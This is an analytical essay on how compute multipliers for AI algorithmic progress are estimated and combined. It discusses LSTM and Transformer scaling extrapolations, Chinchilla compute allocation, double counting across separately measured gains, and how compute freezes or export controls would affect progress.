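The largest runs in the experiments used about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, so a budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP is almost five orders of magnitude beyond them, while the fits cover little more than one. The figure of 1,400 requires even more extrapolation, because the matching LSTM would need over a hundred million times as much compute as the largest LSTM in the study. The lower figure requires less, because it compares an LSTM at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP with a Transformer at $5.6 \times 10^{19}$.

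The 95% intervals on the exponents are narrow, at most 0.001 either way, but they measure only how well a straight line fits the existing points. To test the extrapolation, the researchers widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25%. Their main estimate of the total efficiency gain for 2023, which includes some smaller improvements, is 3,360 times. Changing the gap gave estimates between 485 and 35,860 times.

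That range comes from holding the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed while varying the slope. For example, lowering the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to about 0.0605 raises the compute the LSTM needs to match the Transformer roughly tenfold. If the coefficient $A$ stays fixed instead, the line pivots at 1 FLOP, and the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. This wider range is less informative because it includes curves that don't fit the losses the researchers measured. The narrower range still spans a factor of 74. Varying the irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 had much less effect.

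The total has also changed between versions of the paper. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930, the figure quoted earlier for the comparison with better data. Using 3,360 instead raises the part of the 22,000-fold estimate left for data and everything else from a factor of 3.2 to 6.5.

If better tuning halved the compute the LSTM needed at every size, every multiplier would halve, but the Transformer's advantage would grow with scale just as before. Tuning could remove that growth only if it helped large LSTMs more than small ones. That could happen if the published recipe suits small models and becomes steadily worse as they grow. The researchers refitted the learning rate for each size, which guards against the most obvious version of this problem, but they left most other settings unchanged. The modern Transformer's exponent agrees with the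 range of 0.092 to 0.106 found in an earlier study.

The LSTM's shape is another weak point. Every LSTM behind the main curve has a single layer, so larger ones are wider but no deeper. Two-layer LSTMs did worse in the range tested. But Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs work best with about one layer for every 256 units of width, and the widest LSTM in the text experiments had 384 units. By that rule, an LSTM with 2,560 units should have ten layers. An engineer with $10^{22}$ FLOP available would probably not build the single-layer model that the curve describes.

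### Dividing compute between parameters and text

A multiplier can change with scale even when the architecture stays the same. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found with a model called Chinchilla that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. The earlier advice was wrong partly because the experiments behind it used small models and did not count all their parameters.

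*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes the Chinchilla loss law is correct and uses it to calculate how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, Kaplan's rule divides compute to give a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule can match the Kaplan model's loss with 3.7 times less compute.

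At around $10^{19}$ FLOP, Kaplan's rule is almost as good as the newer one, and the multiplier is close to 1. The multiplier reaches 1.2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and then rises faster.

The paper divides its factor of 1,309 for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer into 352 for the move from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule and 3.7 for the new division of compute. This split mixes two conventions, because the 1,309 is calculated with the compute budget assigned to the newer model, while the 3.7 is calculated with the budget assigned to the model that follows Kaplan's older rule. If the Chinchilla-style model has the budget instead, the same equations give about 7 rather than 3.7.

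Developers may also never have followed Kaplan's rule as closely as the calculation assumes. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on about 780 billion tokens. With the same compute, Kaplan's rule would have produced a model with 2.3 trillion parameters trained on only 180 billion tokens, and the formula gives a multiplier of about 26. Using PaLM's actual parameter and token counts in the Chinchilla law gives a multiplier of 3.6. Ho and colleagues calculated the gain separately and found a similar value of 4 at PaLM's scale and 1.75 at GPT-2's. The 3.7 for 2023 budgets therefore probably overestimates what laboratories gained in practice.

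### Growth of 63% a year, or none

A multiplier that depends on scale can rise every year even if the algorithm stays the same. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer each year with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, the average growth for notable models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that its compute multiplier against an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Measured against an ordinary dense Transformer, which uses all of its parameters for every token, the multiplier would stay at 2.

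Both rates describe the same models. The 63% comes entirely from the larger budgets, at which LSTMs do worse. The fitted exponents in the table above give 48% or 73%, depending on which model has the budget. The paper's figure is therefore plausible but no more exact than the others.

An old improvement can look like a series of new ones when it is compared with its predecessor at ever larger compute budgets. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organization Forethought in August 2026, makes this point about past estimates of algorithmic progress. Someone who saw only the multipliers against the LSTM would probably conclude that researchers were steadily discovering new algorithms.

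The 0% depends on the constant multiplier of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which the paper took from earlier studies. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of these models over dense ones grows with compute, based on more than 300 models trained at the Chinese company Ant Group. The team predicted a multiplier above 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. As a check, they trained a model of this design with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

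If that result holds generally, measuring against the dense Transformer would also show yearly growth for the imaginary developer. The rate is hard to estimate. Forethought cites another study that puts the advantage at 20 times with only $10^{20}$ FLOP, which does not fit well with 7 times at $10^{22}$. *On the Origin* notes that better ways of scaling the number of experts came after the period it covers. The argument does not depend on growth being zero against the dense Transformer, though that was a convenient case. Measured against last year's version of the same design, growth is zero whatever the scaling curves look like.

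A trend against a fixed reference can still be meaningful, and the paper recommends only that researchers name the reference and keep it fixed. The 63% is a reasonable measure of how fast the LSTM is falling behind, but a poor guide to how much next year's algorithms will improve on this year's. Fixing the compute budget as well as the reference helps with estimating that improvement, because an unchanged design then shows no growth against any reference. The choice of budget still matters. The paper estimates that at $10^{16}$ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain it attributes to better hardware.

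### Easy and hard performance levels

Many estimates start from a level of performance instead of a compute budget. The choice of level affects the multiplier in much the same way, because a higher level takes more compute to reach and the multiplier varies with compute. In the LSTM comparison, lowering the target loss raised the multiplier from 7.9 to 29.

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). They retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019, stopped each when it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and found that the compute needed fell 44-fold. A slightly lower target would have made that figure much smaller. Accuracy was measured by allowing five guesses per image. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes through the data, and the other 28 passes raised it only to 79.1%. If its developers had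 stopped after 62 passes, the gain would have been 30-fold.

The roughly tenfold spread in halving times that Erdil and Besiroglu found with this method comes mostly from the very top of the range.

| Accuracy required | Months for the compute needed to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The halving time changes by less than a third between 60% and 84%. It drops sharply only at 88%, roughly the level of the best models of 2021, where the trend is based on few models and a short period.

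This helps explain an apparent disagreement. Hernandez and Brown had worried that their result would depend heavily on the target. But when they repeated the measurement at the level of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, the halving time was 17 months instead of 16. ResNet-50 gets about 76% of images right with one guess, so both targets fall in the part of the table where the choice of target makes little difference.

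For language models, Ho and colleagues tried the same method with three targets and got halving times of 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months. The longest was for the easiest target, the performance of a model called Megatron-LM. They preferred their regression partly because it doesn't require choosing a target.

### How much was the Transformer worth?

Published multipliers for the Transformer range from about 7 to 77, even before anyone extrapolates to the budgets of 2023 with LSTM scaling curves.

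| Source | Older system | Performance matched | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Other language models of the same date | Loss, at $10^{25}$ FLOP | 7.2 |
| Hernandez and Brown | GNMT, a 2016 translation system | Translation quality | 9 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation system | Translation quality | 61 |
| *Rethinking LLM Advancement* | Strong translation systems of 2017 | Translation quality | 20–50 |
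| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | A single-layer LSTM | Loss, at 2017 budgets | 77 |

Hernandez and Brown's two translation figures best isolate the effect of the reference model, because both compare the Transformer with an older LSTM-based system on the same task. Two years of improvements to LSTM translation systems reduced the Transformer's multiplier from 61 to 9. *On the Origin* credits a figure of about 60 to Ho and colleagues, but they were only quoting Hernandez and Brown's 61, and their own estimate is 7.2.

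*Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimated how much compute the Transformer saved, using figures from the paper that introduced it. The best earlier system for English-to-French translation took $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to train, while the smaller Transformer reached similar quality with $3.3 \times 10^{18}$, a saving of 23 times. The larger Transformer took $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and performed about as well as a group of older networks that had used $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, a saving of 52 times. The second comparison somewhat overstates the Transformer's advantage, because combining several networks takes a lot of compute for a small gain in quality.

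The estimate of 7.2 applies to the largest compute budget in the table, so scale cannot explain why it is so low. The statistical method may explain part of it. Ho and colleagues modeled the Transformer's benefit as a constant 4.6% reduction in loss and assumed that every architecture has the same scaling exponents. Their multiplier therefore hardly changes with compute, rising from 6.6 at $10^{22}$ FLOP to 7.2 at $10^{25}$, and could not reflect a difference in slope like the one in the LSTM experiments. Their formula also includes a yearly trend, which may absorb some of the Transformer's benefit because all the Transformers are recent. The older designs in their data kept improving after 2017, so they are a stronger reference than a plain LSTM.

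The comparison reverses when the reference model is the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters and compute budgets of up to $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. At every budget, the xLSTM reached a lower loss than a dense Transformer in the style of Llama 2, so the Transformer's multiplier against it is below 1. The conditions suited the xLSTM. The training sequences were 8,192 tokens long, and the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the length, while the xLSTM's grows only in proportion. Both designs also used a training recipe developed for the xLSTM, and several of the researchers work for NXAI, the company behind it. Still, the result suggests that recurrence itself does not explain the plain LSTM's flat curve. The xLSTM did not exist in 2017, so the plain LSTM remains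 the better reference for what the Transformer added at the time.

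## Why separately measured multipliers cannot simply be multiplied

The Transformer is one of many improvements to language models since 2012. To estimate their combined effect, analysts often take a published multiplier for each known improvement and multiply them together, or equivalently add their logarithms. Thirteen improvements of 1.2 times each, for example, give a combined gain of almost 11 times. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2 times, sometimes twofold and very occasionally tenfold.

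Multiplying the multipliers gives the true total gain only if each one measures what an improvement adds to a system that already has the earlier improvements. Published multipliers rarely do, because each comes from a different paper, with a different starting system and amount of compute.

### The composition rule

System A is the old system, B has one improvement, and C has both. The multiplier from A to B when A has compute $X$ is $f_{AB}(X)$. The correct way to combine two multipliers follows from the definition in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

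1. A with compute $X$ performs as well as B with $X/f_{AB}(X)$.
2. B therefore has only $X/f_{AB}(X)$ to spend, and C matches it with that amount divided by the multiplier from B to C.
3. The multiplier from B to C has to be the one that applies at B's smaller budget, not at $X$.

In symbols,

$$f_{AC}(X) = f_{AB}(X) \times f_{BC}\!\left(\frac{X}{f_{AB}(X)}\right)$$

If the second multiplier is the same at every scale, the two multipliers can simply be multiplied. Suppose instead that the second grows as compute to the power 0.28, as the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does on the fitted curves. Let A have $10^{22}$ FLOP, let the first multiplier be 100, and let the second be 50 at $10^{22}$ FLOP. Their product is 5,000. But B matches A with only $10^{20}$ FLOP, and at that scale the second multiplier is $50/100^{0.28}$, or about 14. The true total is about 1,400, so the simple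 product is 3.6 times too large.

The size of the error depends on the first multiplier and the exponent. With the same exponent, the product is 1.9 times too large if the first multiplier is 10 and 6.9 times too large if it is 1,000. If the second multiplier shrinks with scale, as it does for some data filters, the product is too small.

The direction of the error also reverses if the analyst gives the compute budget $X$ to the newest system, C. B needs more than $X$ to match C, so the multiplier from A to B has to be measured at that larger budget. If multipliers grow with compute, the simple product is then too small. An analyst who doesn't state which system has the budget can therefore overestimate or underestimate the combined gain.

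### Ways to count the same progress twice

Even at a single compute scale, a list of multipliers can contain the same gain more than once. A common cause is a weak baseline. Suppose tuning an optimizer's poor usual settings would make training 1.6 times as efficient. Two teams each compare a tuned new method with the untuned baseline. Each method alone makes training 1.25 times as efficient, so each team reports $1.6 \times 1.25 = 2$. Multiplying the two reports gives 4, which counts the gain from tuning twice. A system with both methods would be only 2.5 times as efficient as the untuned baseline and 1.56 times as efficient as a tuned one.

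Wen and colleagues list ten recent optimizers whose developers claimed speed-ups over AdamW: eight of 2 times, one of 1.4 times and one of 3 times. Most of these optimizers are alternatives to one another, so a training run could not combine all ten speed-ups into their product of 1,075 times. Individual claims like these are still included in tallies of gains. In an online discussion of algorithmic progress, one participant credited the optimizer Muon with a gain of about 2 times. Wen and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.1 times for Muon over a well-tuned AdamW in the largest models they tested.

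Two improvements can also fix the same weakness. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few experts, and some designs discard tokens when too many go to the same expert. Better balancing between experts makes discarding unnecessary. The same participant listed better balancing and not discarding tokens as separate techniques that a published tally had left out, while noting that the first makes the second possible. If each change had a published multiplier of 1.2, multiplying them would give 1.44, but much of that gain could be the benefit of keeping the same tokens, counted twice.

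A third error is to count one gain under two inputs. Suppose a developer's models become six times as efficient, and a better data filter accounts for a factor of 2. An analyst who enters 6 under algorithms and 2 under data reports a gain of 12 instead of 6. The trend estimate by Ho and colleagues already includes gains from cleaner text, so multiplying it by a separate figure for data would count those gains twice. Analysts could make the same mistake with Amodei's multipliers, because readers disagree about whether they include data.

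Distillation causes a similar problem. Suppose a laboratory trains a teacher with $10^{25}$ FLOP, then uses $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train a student that is almost as good. If an analyst ignores the teacher's compute, the student has a multiplier of 30. Applying that multiplier to the teacher's $10^{25}$ FLOP gives an effective compute of $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, although the laboratory has no model better than the teacher. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not let the largest training run reach a higher one.

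Gains from low-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers with fewer bits, can be counted under both hardware and algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives the example of a new chip that handles low-precision numbers efficiently. Engineers adapt their training program to use this feature, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.3. An analyst who credits both the chip and the engineers with a factor of 1.3 counts the same saving twice and reports a gain of 1.69.

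Byrnes describes a related case in which a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%, which raises the congested cluster's throughput 1.5-fold. But if the company doubled its chips, it now performs twice as many operations per second as it did before the purchase, and that doubling already includes the engineers' improvement. Multiplying 2 by 1.5 would overstate the gain as threefold.

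Published utilization figures are consistent with this. In the comments below the essay, one reader collected five of them for large training systems between 2019 and 2025. They ranged from 30% to 55% and did not rise steadily. Engineers did a lot of work in those years, but much of it went into keeping ever larger clusters as efficient as smaller ones had been.

### When growing compute looks like new algorithms

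As the previous section showed, an old improvement's multiplier can keep rising just because compute grows. In an example from Byrnes, developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and change nothing afterward, but the Transformer's advantage still grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 compute budgets.

Multiplying a compute gain by an algorithmic gain counts the algorithmic gain twice if the analyst then applies the product to the improved algorithm's scaling curve. Suppose that compute grew 1,000-fold, and that switching from LSTMs to Transformers was equivalent to a further 10-fold increase in LSTM compute. The total gain is 10,000-fold measured in LSTM compute and 1,000-fold measured in Transformer compute, and both figures are correct. But looking up the 10,000-fold gain on a Transformer's scaling curve would predict the performance of a Transformer with 10,000 times the original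 compute, when the real one has only 1,000 times as much.

Forethought used figures from an earlier version of the LSTM experiments to show how large this effect could be. With compute growing as it did historically, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, so the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 7 months. With compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the gain was only 155-fold and the halving time was about 13 months. Most of that smaller gain still came from a single change, the switch to the Transformer.

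One reader of Byrnes's essay doubts that the trend estimate by Ho and colleagues makes this mistake. Their data include many post-2018 models that vary in date and compute, so the regression should show no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. But the reader concedes that date and compute are strongly correlated, which weakens the argument. The regression also has no term for an advantage that grows with compute, so it could easily attribute that growth to the date.

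### Adding up a decade of progress

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* contains two tallies of this kind and compares both with the 22,000-fold trend.

| Improvement | Multiplier at small scale | Multiplier at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 7.9, including newer components | 352 |
| Better division of compute between parameters and text | not counted | 3.7 |
| Newer components | included in the 7.9 | 2.6, with mixture of experts |
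| Mixture of experts | 2 | included in the 2.6 |
| Better datasets | 3 | not counted |
| Better tokenizers | 1.6 | not counted |
| Product | about 76 | about 3,360 |

The trend estimate is about 290 times the small-scale product but only 6.5 times the product at 2023 budgets. This difference is the paper's main argument that most of the measured progress depends on scale. However, the two columns cover different improvements. Without datasets and tokenizers, the small-scale product is about 16 (7.9 × 2), so the larger budget raises the estimate more than 200-fold for roughly the same set of changes.

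The small-scale column also combines measurements from different scales. The researchers measured the 7.9 near $10^{15}$ FLOP, but the 3 for data comes from a study at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. Most of the older web datasets in that study were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, so the 3 is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of progress. Nobody measured the gain from data at $10^{15}$ FLOP. It could be larger there, because filtering tends to help small models most, or smaller, because a tiny model may learn too little for the quality of its text to matter.

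The 1.6 for tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, probably relies on a weak baseline. It comes from a finding that a poor tokenizer can raise training costs by up to 68%. Byrnes believes this figure comes from comparing good practice with a tokenizer built only from English text but used for several languages, which few developers would have done. As a more realistic comparison, he cites a recent tokenizer that compresses text 0–15% better than the one GPT-2 used in 2019. The paper describes its figures for data and tokenizers as highly uncertain and leaves both out of its main total.

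The 3,360 figure is also less certain because it depends on how the multipliers are combined. If the LSTM has the 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the fitted curves give a multiplier of 235 for a well-proportioned Transformer, and multiplying by the constant 2.6 for newer components gives about 600. If the newest model has that budget instead, an older Transformer would need 2.6 times as much compute to match it. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is larger at that higher budget, so the total is roughly 4,600. The published 3,360 lies between these figures because it uses the larger multiplier for the Transformer but does not adjust it for the later improvements.

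The shortfall relative to the trend is therefore either about 37-fold or about 5-fold, before allowing for error in the curves. The uncertainty in the LSTM's exponent is even larger, as shown in the previous section.

*On the Origin* also compares yearly rates for 2012–2023, with 2.1 times a year for its own total and 2.83 for the trend. Compounded over eleven years, those rates differ by a factor of almost 27, but the totals differ by a factor of only 6.5. This is because Ho and colleagues calculated the trend's total of 22,000 for 2014–2023, and it corresponds to only nine and a half years of growth at 2.83. The comparison of totals is fairer than the comparison of rates because an LSTM like the one in the experiments was available by 2014.

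Multiplying 3,360 by the 3 for data and the 1.6 for tokenizers gives about 16,000, which closes most of the remaining gap to 22,000. But this combines two rough figures from other experiments with a long extrapolation, so the agreement could easily be luck. Epoch AI sees no straightforward way to compare the two sets of numbers, because the older estimates don't account for scale-dependence and so measure something slightly different.

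A longer list of changes would not settle the matter either, because each new entry would need a multiplier measured on top of the others. The reader who credited Muon with a twofold gain objected that the paper had tested six changes while the field had produced more than forty. A member of the research team replied that many of the missing ones, including Muon and recent methods for handling long texts, came after the period the paper covers.

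### Do the gains compound?

These tallies reflect a disagreement about what a compute multiplier is. In *Compute Multipliers*, the machine-learning engineer James Betker reserves the term for discoveries that improve efficiency "across all model scales". Such improvements should still help as models get larger, so a company that keeps finding them should see its advantage grow. Betker adds that a 20% multiplier is worth more than adding 20% more chips, because slow connections might make the larger cluster only 18% faster.

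The definition requires a gain at every scale, but the size of the gain can vary. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would qualify if it rises from 7.9 to 29 and keeps rising with scale, but its multiplier at one scale can't simply be combined with another improvement's multiplier at a different scale. Multiplying them requires the stronger condition that each multiplier is the same at every scale.

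Some more sceptical forecasters have argued in online debates that most multipliers are temporary. A new data filter might triple the efficiency of this year's models but do nothing for next year's, which are large enough to need the text it discards. If researchers then found a different threefold gain for next year's models, both measurements would be right, but those models would be 3 times as efficient as they would have been without either improvement, not 9 times. A gain on a test can also stop mattering if developers no longer care about the ability the test measures. These forecasters accept that a few changes, such as mixture of experts, keep their value, but they expect lasting progress to be much slower than the yearly figures imply.

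The usual reply is that the best-known improvements have lasted. Transformers still outperform plain LSTMs, developers still avoid Kaplan's division of compute between model size and data, and training models to reason will probably remain useful. In its extreme form, the sceptical view would mean that nothing discovered so far will matter for models ten or a hundred times larger, which seems unlikely.

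Evidence from scaling experiments favours treating each improvement separately. Some architectural gains grow with compute, while the multipliers for some data filters fall below 1. The composition rule covers both cases, because an improvement that no longer helps is given a multiplier of 1 at that compute budget. The rule does rule out multiplying yearly gains measured on models of different sizes without checking that the earlier improvements still help.

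Byrnes's view is close to the sceptics', but for a different reason: many improvements have a ceiling. Chips cannot run above 100% utilization, and a number cannot take up less than one bit. A fully optimized training program might be 20 times as fast as a hastily written one, but only 3 times as fast as a later version that already has the easy fixes. Such work can therefore produce a large gain once, but not a tenfold gain every two years indefinitely.

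Byrnes thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm, other than the Transformer and the better division of compute, have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes combined that *On the Origin* covers, and 2 for everything the paper missed. Byrnes makes clear that most of these figures are guesses, and he has never trained a language model. Multiplying the figures to get 9 also assumes that the gains neither overlap nor change with scale. The estimate does not cover all software progress, because he discusses better data, longer texts and post-training separately.

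Byrnes contrasts this with Amodei's guess that algorithmic improvements gave about a fourfold gain a year in 2025. He reads it as implying at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years and suspects that much of that is double-counted hardware. Some readers objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average. The objection has some force, since Amodei mentions an earlier estimate of 1.68 times a year from 2020. If the rate had risen steadily from 1.68 to 4 over seven years, the total would be about 800-fold. Still, Amodei says the older estimate excludes hardware and how efficiently models run on it, which suggests that the fourfold rate includes them. If so, multiplying that rate by growth in compute from better chips would count those chips twice.

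As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, an open program for training small language models written by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A model trained with it matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight chips, at a cost of $73. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of almost 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests splitting that factor as follows.

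| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Product | 600 | 100% |

Only the total and, to some extent, the hardware factor come from data. The hardware factor of 6 follows from a 30% yearly improvement in operations per dollar. The other three factors have to multiply to 100, but 2, 2.5 and 20 would fit just as well. The example shows that Byrnes's account is possible, which is all he claims for it.

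Patel and Han's grid of recipes and datasets can be roughly compared with Byrnes's split, because it also starts from GPT-2's recipe and a close copy of its training text. Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40. Patel and Han's separately measured gains multiply to 44, but their joint measurement implies a gain of about 15, with an error range of roughly 11 to 20. If the joint gain were also 15 for nanochat, hardware and its use would have to explain a factor of 40 instead of 15. The two projects differ in scale and in their tests, so this comparison does not correct Byrnes's split, but it shows how much the split depends on whether the gains from algorithms and data overlap.

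### A tally without double counting

A reliable tally measures a chain of systems instead of collecting numbers from separate papers.

1. Choose the old system, the new system and the test, and state which of the two systems has the compute budget.
2. List every change once, under one input. Decide in advance where to put data filtering and low-precision arithmetic, and whether a teacher's compute counts.
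3. Arrange the changes in a chain, so that each system differs from the previous one by a single change.
4. Tune every system with the same effort, including the oldest.
5. Measure each change against the previous system in the chain. If the old system has the budget, divide that budget by the multipliers found so far and measure the next change at the compute that remains.
6. Train the complete old and new systems, measure the joint gain directly, and compare it with the product.

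Suppose the old system was trained with $10^{21}$ FLOP, and the new one changes the architecture, the filter and the optimizer. At that budget, the architecture change has a multiplier of 20 and the filter change has a multiplier of 2, but the filter's multiplier falls as compute to the power −0.1. The optimizer change has a multiplier of 1.3 at any scale.

| Change | Compute at which to measure it (FLOP) | Multiplier there | Multiplier at $10^{21}$ FLOP |
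|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | $1.0 \times 10^{21}$ | 20 | 20 |
| Filter | $5.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Optimizer | $1.9 \times 10^{19}$ | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Product | | 70 | 52 |

The chain predicts that the new system will match the old one with $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. A different order would change the individual multipliers, but their product would stay the same apart from measurement error.

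The joint retraining is the most important step if the multipliers come from separate papers, because it does not depend on any of them. It also takes less compute than it may seem, because researchers can train the old system on the full budget and match it with a small run of the new one. Matching a large run of the new system could require a run of the old system far larger than a laboratory could afford. For the largest models, researchers can run the check at several smaller scales and see whether the gap between the product and the joint gain grows.

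If the new system in the example needs $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, the joint gain is 50, and the chain overstates it by a factor of 1.4. The gap could come from noise, uneven tuning, or an entry measured outside the chain. *On the Origin* handles such a gap among its smaller improvements by reducing all their logarithms by the same proportion. This gives the right total, but it assumes that each improvement's share of the overlap is proportional to its size on a log scale. Unless further runs show where the overlap lies, it is safer to report the joint gain of 50 and list the factor of 1.4 separately.

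## Whether past shares predict the effect of cutting an input

Forecasters and officials who set export controls want to know how much slower progress would be if one input stopped growing. Even accurate shares describe only past progress, so they may not predict that slowdown.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold each year and better algorithms multiply its effect by 2.5. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, or one order of magnitude, and compute accounts for 0.60 of that. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow by 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, so progress measured on this logarithmic scale would be 60% slower. But this result depends on conditions that can't be inferred from the share alone.

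Past shares predict the effect of a cut only if the average still describes the present. If compute only doubled in the latest year while algorithms improved fivefold, the total would still be tenfold, but freezing compute would remove only 30% of it on a log scale. The return on compute may also have changed. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute was about 40% smaller among the larger models than in the whole sample, so freezing compute at the frontier would reduce progress by less than the average return implies.

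### Two formulas with the same past

Interactions can make the past an even worse guide. The usual formula for capability is $C = A \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. As an extreme alternative, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, capability stays at $T^2$ until compute grows. The next table applies both formulas to the growth rates above, with compute held constant after this year.

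| Year | Compute | Algorithms | Capability, usual formula | Capability, alternative formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 25 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| This year | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First year of the freeze | 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Second year | 100 | 62.5 | 6,250 | 6,250 |
| Third year | 100 | 156 | 15,600 | 10,000 |
| Fourth year | 100 | 391 | 39,100 | 10,000 |

Both formulas also give 400 for last year's algorithms with this year's compute, and 250 for this year's algorithms with last year's compute. Someone who built all four combinations would therefore credit compute with 60% of the gain under either formula. But during a freeze, progress continues indefinitely under one formula and ends in the third year under the other.

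Testing an unusual combination of algorithms and compute could distinguish the two formulas. With this year's algorithms and only 5 units of compute, the usual formula gives 50 and the alternative gives 25. Published models rarely provide such a test because developers seldom train a new design with very little compute, so regressions on those models give little evidence about how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

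### Compute as a cause of better algorithms

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Experiments and other training used the rest. A limit on the size of a single training run would not affect most of that work, while a shortage of chips would affect all of it.

The paper's model gives a rough way to estimate the indirect effect. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, that rate is proportional to the growth rate of research effort, which is the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by the laboratory's spending on each. Suppose researchers and experimental compute both triple every year, and compute makes up two-thirds of the research budget. If experimental compute stops growing, research effort grows $3^{1/3}$-fold, or 1.44-fold, a year. Algorithmic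 progress, measured in logarithms, eventually falls to a third of its former rate.

In the first example, that reduces the algorithms' contribution from 0.40 orders of magnitude a year to 0.13. Progress then slows by 87%, instead of the 60% caused by the loss of growth in training compute alone. The slowdown would be gradual, since the laboratory keeps the chips it already has.

The two-thirds figure is an assumption. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, but nobody outside the laboratories knows how they divide their research budgets. The calculation would also understate the loss if researchers cannot do much without more experiments. One attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.

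Barnett's catalogue of 36 pre-training innovations suggests a smaller loss. Barnett estimates that half of them could have been developed with compute capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, or on eight Nvidia H100 chips. But the catalogue doesn't weight innovations by their multipliers, so the half that couldn't have been developed under these limits could account for most of the gain. Developing the others on eight chips might also have taken longer, because a laboratory with thousands of chips can test many ideas at once and discard most of them.

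If algorithms stopped improving, compute would also grow more slowly, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. The losses from freezing each input separately can therefore add up to more than 100% of the total gain, just as last-in contributions can.

### The dispute over hardware limits

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that limits on hardware would not stop algorithmic progress, because some advances, which it calls compute-independent, help at every scale. Other advances, which it calls compute-dependent, bring their main benefits only with large amounts of compute. A laboratory short of chips could still find and use compute-independent advances.

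The paper's main real-world case is DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained under US export controls using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 11 times as many, 30.84 million, on the more powerful H100 and performed about as well or worse. This is good evidence that export controls did not keep DeepSeek far from the frontier. It is weaker evidence about a freeze, because 2.788 million chip-hours still means a thousand chips running for almost four months. Several of DeepSeek's techniques, including mixture of experts, also fall into the paper's compute-dependent category. And DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem is bans on advanced chips, not money.

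The paper's conclusion that hardware limits would not prevent every gain is modest and almost certainly right. The compute-independent changes tested in the paper had a combined multiplier of at most 3.5, less than a typical year's growth in training compute. According to the paper, controls could still substantially affect compute-dependent advances, which are often the largest.

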